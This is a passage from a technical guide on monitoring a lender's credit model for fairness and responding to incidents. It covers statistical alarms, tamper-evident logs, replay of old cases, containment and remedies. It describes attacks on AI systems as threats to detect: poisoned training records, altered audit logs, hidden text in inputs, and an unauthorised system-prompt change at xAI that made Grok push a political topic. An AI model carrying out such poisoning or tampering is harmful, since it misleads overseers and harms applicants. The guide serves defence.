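The gap has widened by 6 points, about 3.4 times the standard error of 1.76 points. A change that large would occur by chance only about once in 1,500 comparisons. The same 120 lost approvals changed both the gap and the total, but in the total they are spread over 10,000 people.

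| Comparison | Change | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval rate, month against month | −1.2 points | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Group B's approval rate, month against month | −6 points | 1.58 | 3.8 |
| Gap, month against month | +6 points | 1.76 | 3.4 |
| Gap, week against week | +6 points | 3.52 | 1.7 |
| Gap, one month against the average of the previous 12 | +6 points | 1.29 | 4.6 |

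Group B's own rate gives a slightly stronger signal than the gap, but it would also fall in a recession, when the lender might approve fewer people in both groups. The gap removes much of that shared movement but doesn't show how each group's rate changed, so staff should report both. In an example from *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), the gap in false positive rates narrowed by 8.5 points because the rate fell by 8.3 points in one group and rose slightly in the other.

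Each weekly figure carries less information than a monthly one, even though weekly checks look more vigilant. A week has about a quarter of a month's applicants, so the standard error is about twice as large. The 6-point change is then only 1.7 standard errors, which is no more convincing than the fall in total approvals.

The last row shows an easy improvement, which is to compare the new month with a year of stable history so that chance variation in the older figure nearly disappears. If the lender raises an alarm at 3 standard errors, a true 6-point widening would trigger it about two-thirds of the time when staff compare single months, and about 95% of the time when they compare a month with the previous year.

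These formulas assume that applicants are independent of each other. Brokers submit applications in batches and applications vary by season, so real figures may vary more than the formulas allow for. The lender should calculate how much its gap has varied in past months and use that figure if it is larger than the formula's.

### Adding up small changes week by week

While the lender waits for a full month of data, group B loses about 30 approvals each week. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) lets the lender use weekly data without judging each week alone. It keeps a running total of how far the gap has exceeded a reference level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A week with a gap below the reference level reduces the total, but never below zero.

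The lender's usual gap is 6 points, and it wants to detect a rise to 12. It can set the reference level halfway between, at 9, and the alarm limit at 5. With some invented weekly figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Week | Gap | Gap minus 9 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the new model | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| One week before | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| First week with the new model | 10 | +1 | 1 |
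| Second week | 13 | +4 | 5 |
| Third week | 12 | +3 | 8 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would have raised an alarm alone, because 3 standard errors above the usual gap is about 13.5 points. If the weeks are independent and the usual gap really is 6 points, this monitor would take two or three weeks on average to detect a rise in the gap to 12 points, and would raise a false alarm roughly once a decade.

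Monitoring settings copied from elsewhere can raise an alarm too late to be useful. Narla tested a CUSUM that counts only the part of a gap above 11 points and raises an alarm once the total passes 10. At the lender's gap of 12, each check would add 1 point, so the alarm would come at the eleventh check. With monthly checks, group B would have lost more than 1,300 approvals by then. Narla's limits were reasonable for their original purpose, which was to find out whether a fairness correction had ever brought the gap below 10 points. The test also used a simulated shift, so it does not show how the monitor would perform on a live system.

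Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a related problem when they tested a CUSUM on artificial patient data covering 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the set of simulated patients than on the disease. A limit tuned on one population may therefore fail on another. The lender should tune its limit on its own past data and retune it when it enters a new market.

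The lender's monitor might never detect a lasting rise to 8 points, because that is below its reference level of 9. To catch a patient attacker, the lender also needs either its pre-release comparison with a fixed older model or a second CUSUM with a lower reference level and a slower response.

### Why watching everything produces false alarms

Suppose the lender watches four measures for each of five groups, or 20 figures, and raises an alarm whenever one moves by 2 standard errors. If nothing has changed, each figure has about a 4.6% chance of raising an alarm at each check, so the lender should expect about 11 false alarms a year from monthly checks and 47 from weekly ones. At 3 standard errors, the chance is about 0.27%, and the expected number falls to fewer than one a year from monthly checks and about three from weekly ones.

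Raising the limit further as the list grows would eventually make the lender miss real problems. To watch 100 figures a month and keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the lender would need a limit of about 3.5 standard errors. The doubling of group B's gap, at 3.4 standard errors, would not raise an alarm. The lender should therefore choose in advance a short list of figures that can raise an alarm, and review the rest monthly without automatic alerts. Someone who looks through 100 figures after the event will nearly always find one that seems alarming.

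The approval gap, the disparate impact ratio and group B's approval rate all depend on group B's approvals, so a chance dip in those approvals can set off all three alarms. Staff should not treat the three alarms as independent evidence.

Checking one figure repeatedly raises the risk of false alarms, just as checking many figures once does. An ordinary 95% range is right 95% of the time only at a single moment chosen in advance. If staff watch a live dashboard and act the first time the range excludes the usual gap, they will be wrong much more often than 5% of the time. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update their estimate of bias after every event. One type gives an error range that holds at all times together, which a dashboard needs if people can check it whenever they like. The other type gives a range that holds only at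 each time taken separately.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), ignoring chance variation leads both to false alarms and to missed harms, including small but real differences in large groups. A fixed rule such as "investigate any gap over 10 points" will often flag a group of 50 people by chance and miss a steady 5-point gap that affects thousands.

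### Combinations that matter

The shared record allows the lender to use a lower limit when something else suspicious has happened. For example, the lender might raise an alarm when the gap changes by 3 standard errors, or when it changes by 2 and an unusual login or new data source affected that version of the model. Suppose such events affect one version in ten. The 11 false alarms a year at 2 standard errors would fall to about one, and the 3-standard-error rule would add fewer than one more. The combined rule could also detect a change sooner. Compared with a year of history, a 6-point change is about 2.4 standard errors after one week, so if a suspicious event affected that version, the change would trigger an alarm in the first week more often than not.

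The benefit depends on such events being rare. If every version uses a new data source, the lower limit always applies and the false alarms return.

Staff should match events to the gap by model version, not by date. With quarterly retraining, someone could alter the loan table in July without affecting any decision until October. A tool that looks for unusual logins in the week the gap widened would miss the one in July.

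Other combinations also mean more than their parts:

| Signals that appear together | Why they matter together |
|---|---|
| The commonest reason for refusing group B changes from area to income, but the model version and scores do not change | The explanation software may have changed, not the model |
| The model's own gap widens, and officers overturn more of its refusals in group B | Final approvals may hide a fault in the model |
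| One broker's applications cluster just above the cut-off, after thousands of requests to the online quote tool | Someone may have worked out the scoring formula |
| The document assistant slows down, and refusals for missing documents rise in one group | Delays may be causing wrong refusals |
| The recorded gap shrinks, but group B receives as many refusal letters as before | Someone may have altered the log |

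A single innocent cause can produce several signals at once. If the lender buys loans from a new seller, monitoring may show a new data source, a night login by the contractor loading the records, and a wider gap because the seller charged group B more. A combination of signals is therefore a reason to investigate, but the investigation has to establish the cause separately.

### Late, missing and sparse data

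Correct answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. In lending, for example, a lender that counts a loan as defaulted after three missed payments cannot record a default until about four months after paying out the money. Calibration and equalised odds depend on these recorded outcomes, so they will always describe an older model than the one in use.

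Missed first payments give an earlier warning. Suppose about 115 of the lender's 5,760 new borrowers (2%) normally miss their first payment, with a standard error of about 11. If a fraud ring took 50 loans and repaid nothing, the count would rise to about 165 within a few weeks. Repayment data still leave out the good borrowers whom the lender refused. To find some of them, the lender could approve a small random sample of people just below the cut-off, though this would cost money.

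Some applicants' group membership may also be missing. If only 60% of applicants state their group, and the gap is the same among the rest, the 6-point change falls from 3.4 standard errors to about 2.6. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't, so staff should track the share of missing answers as a separate signal. Moving 222 of group B's refused applicants into "group not stated" would hide the wider gap just as effectively as deleting their refusals from the log.

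Some companies guess group membership from surnames or addresses, and wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose the lender mislabels 10% of group A as B and 20% of group B as A, and these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. The group labelled B then contains 1,600 real members of B and 800 members of A. When the real gap widens from 6 points to 12, the measured gap widens from 3.7 to 7.4, about 60% of its real size, and the change falls to about 2.2 standard errors.

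*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes an exercise that helps with this. The reader audits an AI agent's log by measuring the gap between groups, comparing people with similar risk, and then counting how many people the agent had assigned to the wrong group. Comparing people with similar risk helps the lender separate a change in its applicants from a change in how it treats them. The older fixed model's score is a safer measure of risk than the current model's, which the lender should not use. If poisoned data lowered the current model's scores for group B, people with equal scores would still receive equal treatment, and the comparison would make the model look fair.

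Changes in small groups take longer to detect. If 100 women over 60 from group B apply each month, a fall in their approval rate from 54% to 48% is only 0.85 standard errors. The lender would need about a year of applications before the change and a year after it to reach 3 standard errors. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a monitoring service with a default minimum of 200 people per group. Even at that size, a measured approval rate of 54% could be 7 points too high or too low.

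Leaving small groups out of the report would hide the kind of harm that Jagielski and colleagues showed an attacker could aim at them. The report can instead mark these groups "too few people to tell" and give the smallest change the test could have detected. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the test covered the wrong features, or the group was too small. Staff can also read individual files from small groups, which requires no minimum group size.

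### Privacy and cost

A log with every applicant's income, score, reasons for refusal and group would be valuable to an intruder. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify people. Participants in their workshops asked how to review logs while preserving privacy, but their report does not settle the question.

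The lender can reduce the risk by storing group membership in a separate table, under a code that links it to the decision records. Software joins the two to calculate rates, and most staff see only the results. Security analysts need account names and times but rarely an applicant's income. Reports should leave out groups of fewer than about ten people, because a reader might recognise someone in them. Before building any of this, the lender has to establish whether it may legally collect group data at all.

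Keeping less data also makes monitoring harder, because if the lender deletes individual records after six months, it cannot connect most loans with their outcomes. The lender could keep the credit model's inputs and outputs until the loans end and delete the uploaded bank statements sooner, after saving the figures that the assistant extracted from them.

Storage is cheap for a credit model, since 10,000 records a month at 20 kilobytes each take up 200 megabytes. Language models cost more to log because their documents and written outputs are longer. Staff time is usually the larger expense. If two people need a day to check each alarm, 47 false alarms a year take 94 working days, and cutting them to two would reduce that to four days. Choosing better alarm limits may therefore save more than buying cheaper software.

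A company that can't afford the whole system should start with the monthly gap, the list of model and data versions, and the access log. Those three would have been enough to connect the lender's night-time login with group B's lost approvals.

### Protecting the figures from tampering

All these calculations depend on accurate records. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) states that audit logs generally have no protection against someone editing past entries to pass an audit. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, found that altered outputs can hide problems from both fairness and feature-attribution audits.

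The remedy is to recompute the figures from protected raw records. The credit system should save each record at the time of the decision, before any reporting software handles it, in a store that accepts new entries but does not allow changes. Later outcomes and corrections go in as new entries that refer to the original entry. People evaluated on these figures should not control the store. An independent person, such as an internal auditor, then calculates the approval rates and gaps directly from the store and compares them with the monthly report.

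The auditor should also check the store against records that other departments keep. If someone had kept 222 refusals out of the store, the lender would have 2,000 applications from group B but only 1,778 recorded decisions, and 1,040 refusal letters but only 818 recorded refusals. To hide the gap from this check, they would also have to change the application system and the mailing records.

The auditor should run a random sample of stored applications through a protected copy of the model, because counting will not reveal a changed score. If someone had altered 222 of the month's 10,000 outputs, a sample of 200 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can recalculate the attributions for the same sample. For the document assistant, it is better to compare the extracted figures, because the assistant may word its summaries differently each time.

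Cryptography can make later edits visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a record's contents, and even a small edit produces a different code. If each record includes the hash of the one before it, changing an old record creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next. An insider who controls the whole store could recalculate every later hash, so the lender should send the latest hash to an outside party each day. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that such logs existed long before current AI systems. It also warns that logging can support human oversight but is not oversight by itself.

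None of this helps if the record was false when the system wrote it. A forged payslip produces an intact record of a false income, and a compromised credit system can send false outputs to the store. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that an audit can use only the logs the system's designers chose to keep. If the lender never recorded which data trained each version of its model, no later calculation can link the loan table to group B's refusals.

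## Telling an attack from drift or a fault, and responding

In the third week after version 14 of the lender's credit model goes live, the running total of the approval gap passes its limit and sets off an alarm. Staff know that the gap between groups A and B has risen from about 6 points to about 12, but they don't know why. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Many organisations have not decided how to respond to such an alarm. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

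The lender needs to find the cause, but it also needs to stop wrongly refusing people in the meantime. This section covers the investigation first because some ways of stopping the harm destroy evidence.

### From the alarm to a cause

Staff first check that the gap was measured correctly. Someone outside the model team recalculates it from the protected store and compares the number of refusals with the number of refusal letters. Some alarms will turn out to be measurement errors. For example, if a software update started counting "approved, awaiting documents" as a refusal, and group B has to upload documents more often, B's recorded approval rate would fall even though the lender was approving the same people.

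To preserve the records, staff next copy both model versions, their training tables and settings, the stored applications and the access logs, save a hash of each copy, and switch off any automatic deletion. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making these copies before containment. For language models, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds prompts, retrieved sources and calls to other software, because without them it can be hard to prove how someone manipulated the system. Group B is losing about four approvals a day, so taking an hour to copy files does little harm, but taking a week would mean about 30 more lost approvals.

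Staff then estimate when the change happened. About 67 people from group B apply each day, so the group's daily approval rate has a standard error of 6 points, as large as the fall. Staff can therefore use approval rates to date the change to within a week or two, but not to a particular day. They list everything that changed in that window, and all changes to the training data between versions 13 and 14.

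How quickly the gap widened doesn't reliably distinguish an attack from drift. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which helped write the joint guidance on AI data security mentioned earlier, advises that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. But the same guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that would change a model's inputs overnight without an attack. An attacker can also work slowly. Anything that enters through retraining, whether poisoned data or an old archive, will look abrupt because the new model replaces the old one in a single day.

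Drift-detection software does not settle whether a model is under attack either. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a common drift detector on models for internet-connected devices while flipping some training labels, and found no clear overlap between the detector's alarms and the flipped records. Attackers can also target the detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied a set-up in which the owner retrains a malware classifier on the samples the detector ranks as most unusual. An attacker can try to get poisoned samples chosen for that training. Some attacks that fooled the classifier did not work well on the detectors. Still, a lender that answers every drift alarm by retraining on the newest data may be training the model on the records that caused the alarm.

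### Replaying old cases

Comparing versions 13 and 14 shows what changed: the training table, the settings, or the code that prepares the inputs. Replaying stored applications through both versions shows whether the change matters. The lender runs group B's applications from September, before version 14, and from October, after it. These approval rates are invented:

| | September's applications | October's applications |
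|---|---|---|
| Version 13 | 54% | 54% |
| Version 14 | 48% | 48% |

Each version approves the same share of applicants in both months, so the applicants have not changed in a way that affects approvals. Version 14 approves fewer people than the old version in both months, so the new version caused the drop. If the cause had instead been a car dealer closing in B's part of town, both versions would approve 54% of September's applicants and 48% of October's.

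Staff should also check that each replay reproduces the decisions the lender made. If version 14 approves 54% of October's applicants in the replay but the live system approved 48%, something outside the model has changed, such as the cut-off or the software that passes on the result. The replay should start from the original forms, because replaying the stored inputs would repeat any error made in converting the forms.

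Replaying is much more precise than comparing months. Suppose that, of September's 2,000 applicants from B, version 14 refuses 150 whom version 13 approved and approves 30 whom version 13 refused. The net loss is 120 approvals, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of √(150 + 30 − 120² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000, or 0.66 points. The loss is about nine standard errors, compared with 3.8 for the month-to-month fall in B's approval rate.

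The document assistant is harder to replay because its output can vary between runs, a problem Microsoft also raises in its incident response advice. If a fault appears in one run in ten, a single rerun will miss it 90% of the time, and 20 reruns will all miss it 12% of the time. The supplier may also have already withdrawn the version that produced the fault, so staff need the original output as evidence.

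### Sources, access and rival explanations

Staff retrain version 14 without each source in turn, as in the tests before release. The gap falls to 6.5 points when they leave out the file of loans bought from a new seller, which suggests that this file contributes to the gap. They take 100 of group B's recorded defaults from the file and ask the seller for the payment records. Thirty of the 100 borrowers had repaid in full.

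Access to training data matters at this stage. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on sampling the training data, and the team without access to it failed. A company that rents its model may lack that access too.

The access log is less conclusive. The 2 a.m. login in September was made by a contractor loading the seller's file, and the log shows no edits to older records. That makes an intrusion at the lender less likely but does not rule out an attack through the seller's file. Data poisoning and prompt injection can both happen without malware, a stolen password or a break-in, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out.

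Finally, staff test each explanation against evidence that could contradict it.

| Cause | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Old and new versions both approve fewer of the recent applicants; outside facts, such as a closed dealer, explain the change | The new version decides old applications differently |
| Pipeline error | Prepared inputs differ from the original forms in a regular way, such as every distance being wrong by the same factor; the errors start with a software release | The errors affect only selected people |
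| Long-standing bias | The gap appears in versions going back years, or arrived with an archive of old verdicts; the records themselves are genuine | Payment records contradict the training data |
| Poisoning | False records cluster in one group, near the cut-off or under one account; removing them narrows the gap | A large sample matches the payment records |
| Hostile inputs | Employers or banks disown the documents; applications from one broker share odd features; removing hidden text changes the answer | Independent checks confirm the inputs |

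There may be more than one cause. False records could account for 4 of the 6 extra points and a change in applicants for the other 2, so staff should keep investigating after they find one explanation that fits.

### Why intent often stays unknown

The lender now knows that its loan table contains false defaults and that they widened the gap, but not whether anyone added them deliberately. The seller's software might use a single code, "account closed", for both defaults and early repayments. If the seller's customers in group B refinanced more often, an honest mistake in converting the data would record many of them as defaulters.

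That explanation can be checked, because all 30 false records would carry the same code. If the codes differ and someone edited the records one at a time on different days, a mistake is harder to believe. Even then, a log identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it, and identifying the person does not establish a motive. An employee might have been hiding bad paperwork with no thought of group B. Attempts at concealment, repetition after a correction, or messages and payments would be better evidence of intent, but the seller would hold most of that evidence, and the lender has no right to search there.

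The lender's report should therefore state separately that the records are false, that they caused most of the change, that a particular account created them, and that the motive is unknown. Reporting "no evidence of an attack" would be misleading if staff could not look where such evidence would be found.

### An unauthorised change at xAI

Something similar happened in public in May 2025, although the change was to a language model's instructions. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can summon it by tagging its account. On 14 May it began answering dozens of posts with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*).

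xAI's explanation came the next day. In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the company dated the cause to about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May, when someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this broke its internal policies and that it had carried out a thorough investigation.

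xAI's account gives the time in "PST", but California was on daylight time in May. If xAI meant local time, anyone who took "PST" literally would look an hour too late in other logs. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) also dates the statement 16 May, although it was still Thursday 15 May in the United States. Investigators avoid such confusion by converting every log to one time zone before building a timeline.

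xAI found that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company did not disclose who was responsible, according to Neowin, so outsiders cannot judge the motive. The full extent of the change's effects is uncertain too. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was the cause.

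xAI responded in three ways. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and invited comments on every change, as IT-Online also reported. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes the other two, extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review and a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems miss. Only the extra checks deal directly with the bypassed review. Publication helps outsiders notice a change, but it does not prove that the running system uses the published prompt. A promise of tighter control also might not be enough, since xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

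Almost everything known about the cause comes from xAI. Its account is plausible, because an instruction in the prompt would explain both the sudden start and the odd replies to unrelated posts. The lender could detect the same kind of change in its document assistant by hashing the live system's instructions every few minutes and comparing the result with the hash of the approved copy. A poisoned loan table would be harder to detect, because no single row reveals the attack.

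### How likely a flagged alarm is to be an attack

Suppose the lender's AI systems together raise 40 alarms a year, and an attack causes one of those alarms. A quick security check flags 90% of alarms caused by attacks and 10% of the rest. These figures are invented.

| | Alarms a year | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Other cause | 39 | 3.9 | 35.1 |
| Total | 40 | 4.8 | 35.2 |

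The check flags about 4.8 alarms a year, of which 0.9 are attacks, so a flagged alarm has a 19% chance (0.9 ÷ 4.8) of being an attack. This is low even though the check catches 90% of attacks, because other causes are 39 times as common as attacks, and wrongly flagging just 10% of them produces most of the flags.

A 19% chance of an attack justifies a closer look at the access log but is a poor basis for accusing an employee. If a second check with the same error rates also flagged the alarm, the probability would rise to about 67%, provided the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both react to night-time logins, the second adds almost no information. An alarm that the first check does not flag has about a 0.3% chance of being an attack.

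The result depends heavily on how common attacks are, which nobody knows well. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. At that rate, two of the lender's 40 alarms would be attacks, and a flagged alarm would have a 32% chance of being one. But the figure covers incidents reported in the public media, not alarms inside a company. The incidents also predate the spread of assistants that read web pages, and successful attackers try to avoid publicity. The lender should start from a rough figure like this and replace it with its own history as that builds up.

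### Stopping the harm

The cause may take weeks to find, so Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan, written before it goes live, for what to do with the system in the meantime. The lender has five main choices, which it can combine. The workload estimates assume 15 minutes to review a refusal and 30 minutes to decide an application from scratch.

| Choice | What it costs | How it can fail |
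|---|---|---|
| Human review of refusals | 1,060 hours a month for all 4,240 refusals | Officers may trust the model's recommendation and its explanation |
| Return to an earlier model | Older data and the loss of any real improvements | The earlier version may be compromised too; it may fall for the same hostile inputs |
| Block a source | Honest clients of a blocked broker suffer; the next model may have less data about group B | A model already trained on the source keeps what it learned |
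| Clear an assistant's memory | Buyers lose their genuine preferences | The assistant may read the hostile page again and save the same note |
| Suspend the system | 5,000 hours a month, or more than 30 full-time officers; otherwise applicants wait | Officers may discriminate as well |

Human review takes much less time if officers read only the applications that version 14 refuses and version 13 would approve. If there are 150 of these a month from group B and 40 from group A, the review takes about 48 hours. This rule also avoids choosing applications by group. Officers should decide each case before they see the model's recommendation and explanation.

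Containment can also be partial. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies real responses to AI incidents, includes a category for pausing or limiting a system only in certain contexts, regions or sectors. The lender could stop automatic refusals and leave automatic approvals running. If it suspected a fraud ring, it would do the opposite. Similarly, the purchasing assistant could be allowed to recommend suppliers but not place orders. According to KPMG, a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity lists disabling a model's autonomy as a containment procedure.

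Going back to version 13 takes minutes, but someone has to establish that it is safe. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists returning to "known-safe" versions among the jobs of AI providers. If an intruder had been able to edit the loan table since the spring, version 13 would contain false records too. Its ordinary 6-point gap would be only weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor or very gradual poisoning would not show up in that figure.

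Staff should look for the earliest suspicious access, not just the event that drew their attention. Before restoring the model, they should change passwords and access tokens, or the intruder can alter the restored version. They should then restore the most recent model version whose training table matches a hash saved before the date of that access, and test it on the protected clean records.

In this case, the lender would do best to copy the evidence, return to version 13 the same day and have officers review the applications for which the two versions gave different results. Suspending the system would make thousands of people wait to protect a few hundred. Suspension would make more sense if the lender could not trust any earlier version, or if the system could do serious harm before a person could intervene.

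### Finding and rescoring the people affected

An applicant wrongly refused a loan loses the same thing whether an attacker or a badly converted file caused the error. In the base-rate example, 39 of the 40 alarms are not caused by attacks, so a lender that corrected decisions only after finding an attacker would leave most of the harm in place and reward attackers for hiding well. The lender can start correcting decisions once it knows which were wrong, and investigate the cause separately.

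One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" The lender can backtrack because each decision record names the model version. By the time staff switch models, version 14 has decided a month of applications and refused 4,240 people. The lender removes the false records, trains and tests version 15, and uses it to rescore all 4,240, including those in group A. Each application should be rescored with the details as they stood when version 14 scored it, because a later missed payment may be a result of the refusal.

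Suppose version 15 would have approved 190 of the applicants version 14 refused, 150 from group B and 40 from group A. The approval figures showed a net difference of only 120 for group B because version 14 had also approved 30 people in that group whom version 15 would refuse. The lender should leave those 30 loans in place, since the borrowers did nothing wrong, and watch for early signs of repayment difficulty.

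Version 15 makes mistakes too, so officers should read the files of people just above and just below its cut-off. The lender then writes to those it wrongly refused, explains that the decision was faulty and offers a new decision without a fee. The lender should check that the loan is still affordable, because a person's income may have fallen since October and an automatic offer could do more harm. If it told a credit bureau or a broker about the refusal, it should correct that information as well.

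Rescoring the refusals will miss some people. Some applicants whom version 14 approved may have paid a higher interest rate because it gave them a lower score. Others were rightly refused but received the wrong reason, and need a new letter. Others gave up when the assistant asked for another document. The decision records can identify the first two groups, and the application system may hold unfinished forms from the third.

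The remedy depends on the cause. If the car dealer's closure explains the whole change, version 15 would make the same decisions and the lender doesn't need to send any letters, though it might still ask whether its stricter treatment of unsecured loans is justified. If the bias is long-standing, it has no start date, so the lender should rescore as far back as its records allow. If someone used forged documents, rescoring the same inputs will repeat the mistake, so staff have to verify the documents first. Legal deadlines for telling regulators may run during this work.

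### Current guidance

Official US guidance on responding to AI incidents is still being developed. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard for responding to security incidents and covers cybersecurity as a whole. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking which example incidents would justify new guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin about a report on the workshop, lists updating the standard as future work. (The bulletin uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the workshop's slides had "AI".) The draft profile that KPMG describes was also preliminary, and NIST accepted comments on it until the end of January 2026.

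At the same workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separate workstreams for two categories of incident, attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. The division suits people who write standards, but the lender cannot tell which category its alarm belongs to until the investigation is nearly over. The lender therefore needs one procedure for receiving alarms, preserving evidence and containing harm, and can divide the work later.

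The Coalition for Secure AI comes closer to this. In its framework, the Coalition lists drift, poisoning, bias and unexplainable decisions together as incident types, and tells companies to prepare playbooks for bias and drift. But its six sample playbooks all deal with attacks. A lender that adopted them unchanged would have instructions for a poisoned document store but not for a gap that had doubled for no known reason.

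### Checking that the repair worked

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends testing a repaired system against performance and fairness limits, and trying to reproduce the attack, before restoring it to full service. It also recommends a phased return with closer monitoring. The lender first replays October's applications through version 15 to see whether the gap returns to about 6 points. Staff also run version 15 on the protected clean records and check the results for small groups as well as large ones, because removing the seller's file may have removed useful data about group B.

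Next, staff put similar false defaults into an isolated copy of the loan table and run the checks that failed to stop version 14. If the false records get through again, the lender has repaired the model but not the weakness that let them in. Staff should also vary the records, because a check written to catch those 30 defaults may miss others that differ slightly.

A phased return can falsely reassure the lender when the groups are small. If version 15 decides a random 10% of applications for a month, only about 200 of them will come from group B. The standard error of the gap would be about 3.9 points, too large to reliably distinguish a gap of 6 points from one of 12. The lender would learn more by having version 15 score every application for a few weeks while version 13 and the officers still make the decisions. The lender can then compare the versions on the same people, as in the replay.

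After full release, one month of decisions gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is small enough to show that the gap has not gone back to 12. Staff should restart the running total from zero when version 15 takes over and keep comparing the new model with the fixed older one. Evidence on repayments will take several more months. If the source of the false defaults is still unknown by then, the seller's files should stay out of the loan table, even if the approval figures look good.

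## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

The seller's files will stay out of the loan table only if someone has the authority to exclude them. The head of lending may want the extra data, the data team may find the format correct, and security staff may have closed their case. The lender needs to decide in advance who does each job, who may stop a system and who decides when teams disagree, though the law settles some of these questions.

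### Dividing the work

| Role | Before release | In service | During an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner (head of lending) | States what the model is for and accepts the remaining risk in writing | Reviews officers' overrides; pays for monitoring | Organises human review of refusals |
| Data and model teams | Record provenance; run the checks for poisoned data | Investigate odd inputs | Replay old cases; retrain |
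| Security | Limits who can change data, models and settings | Watches access | Preserves evidence; traces accounts |
| Independent reviewers | Repeat the tests for bias, reliability and explanations | Recalculate the gap from protected records | Confirm the cause; test the repair |
| Legal staff | Decide which laws apply and what group data the lender may hold | Check refusal letters | Decide whom to notify, and by when |
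| Suppliers | Hand over documents and test results | Give notice of changes | Hand over logs and evidence |

The head of lending should answer for the model's results, because that person controls the budget and benefits from the loans. For the same reason, someone else should decide whether the model is sound. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge" as the work of people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. A junior analyst who reports to the head of lending may have the expertise but lacks the independence and standing.

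Companies that buy their AI often leave all the responsibility to the supplier. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, lists "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception among companies that use high-risk systems.

### Who may stop a system

Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. Anyone on call from security, the model team or independent review should be able to return to the last approved version, or switch off automatic refusals, without asking permission. While version 14 was running, group B lost about four approvals a day, so about 12 people would have missed out on a loan during a three-day wait for a committee. A needless return to version 13 would have done little harm, since the lender had been satisfied with it a few weeks earlier.

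Full suspension would take about 5,000 hours of officers' time a month, so the head of lending or a named deputy should make that decision. If neither answers within two hours, the person on call may go ahead. Restarting should require agreement from the head of lending and the independent reviewers, and from security if anyone suspects an attack.

EU law will require something similar. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a company using a high-risk system must give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. An officer who sees an alarm but must wait for a director's approval to stop the system does not have much authority. The lender should rehearse a stop at least once a year, since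 most of the professionals in ISACA's survey did not know how long a stop would take.

### When security and fairness aims conflict

Suppose someone floods the lender's chat assistant with hostile messages, and security staff want to tighten the filter. The stricter setting would wrongly block 2% of legitimate messages in the main language and 10% in the less common one, well beyond the lender's limit. In three days, about 900 customers write in the main language and 100 in the other, so the filter would wrongly block 18 messages in the main language and 10 in the other. One person can find and answer those 28 the same day, provided the attack does not bury them among thousands of blocked messages. The lender can therefore accept the stricter filter for three days if a person reads what it blocks. The setting should then lapse unless somebody renews it, because an emergency measure with no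 expiry date can easily become the normal one.

The teams can't agree to discriminate unlawfully or to withhold reasons that the law requires. Within those limits, the head of lending chooses. If security or the independent reviewers object, the question goes to an executive who runs neither lending nor security, such as the chief risk officer. That executive decides within one working day and writes down why.

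The two teams can often find a better option by discussing the problem together. For example, if security wants to block a broker whose clients mostly belong to group B, the lender could instead verify the documents in every application that shares the suspicious feature, whichever broker sent it. This deals with the forgeries without cutting off honest clients.

### One joint team or several

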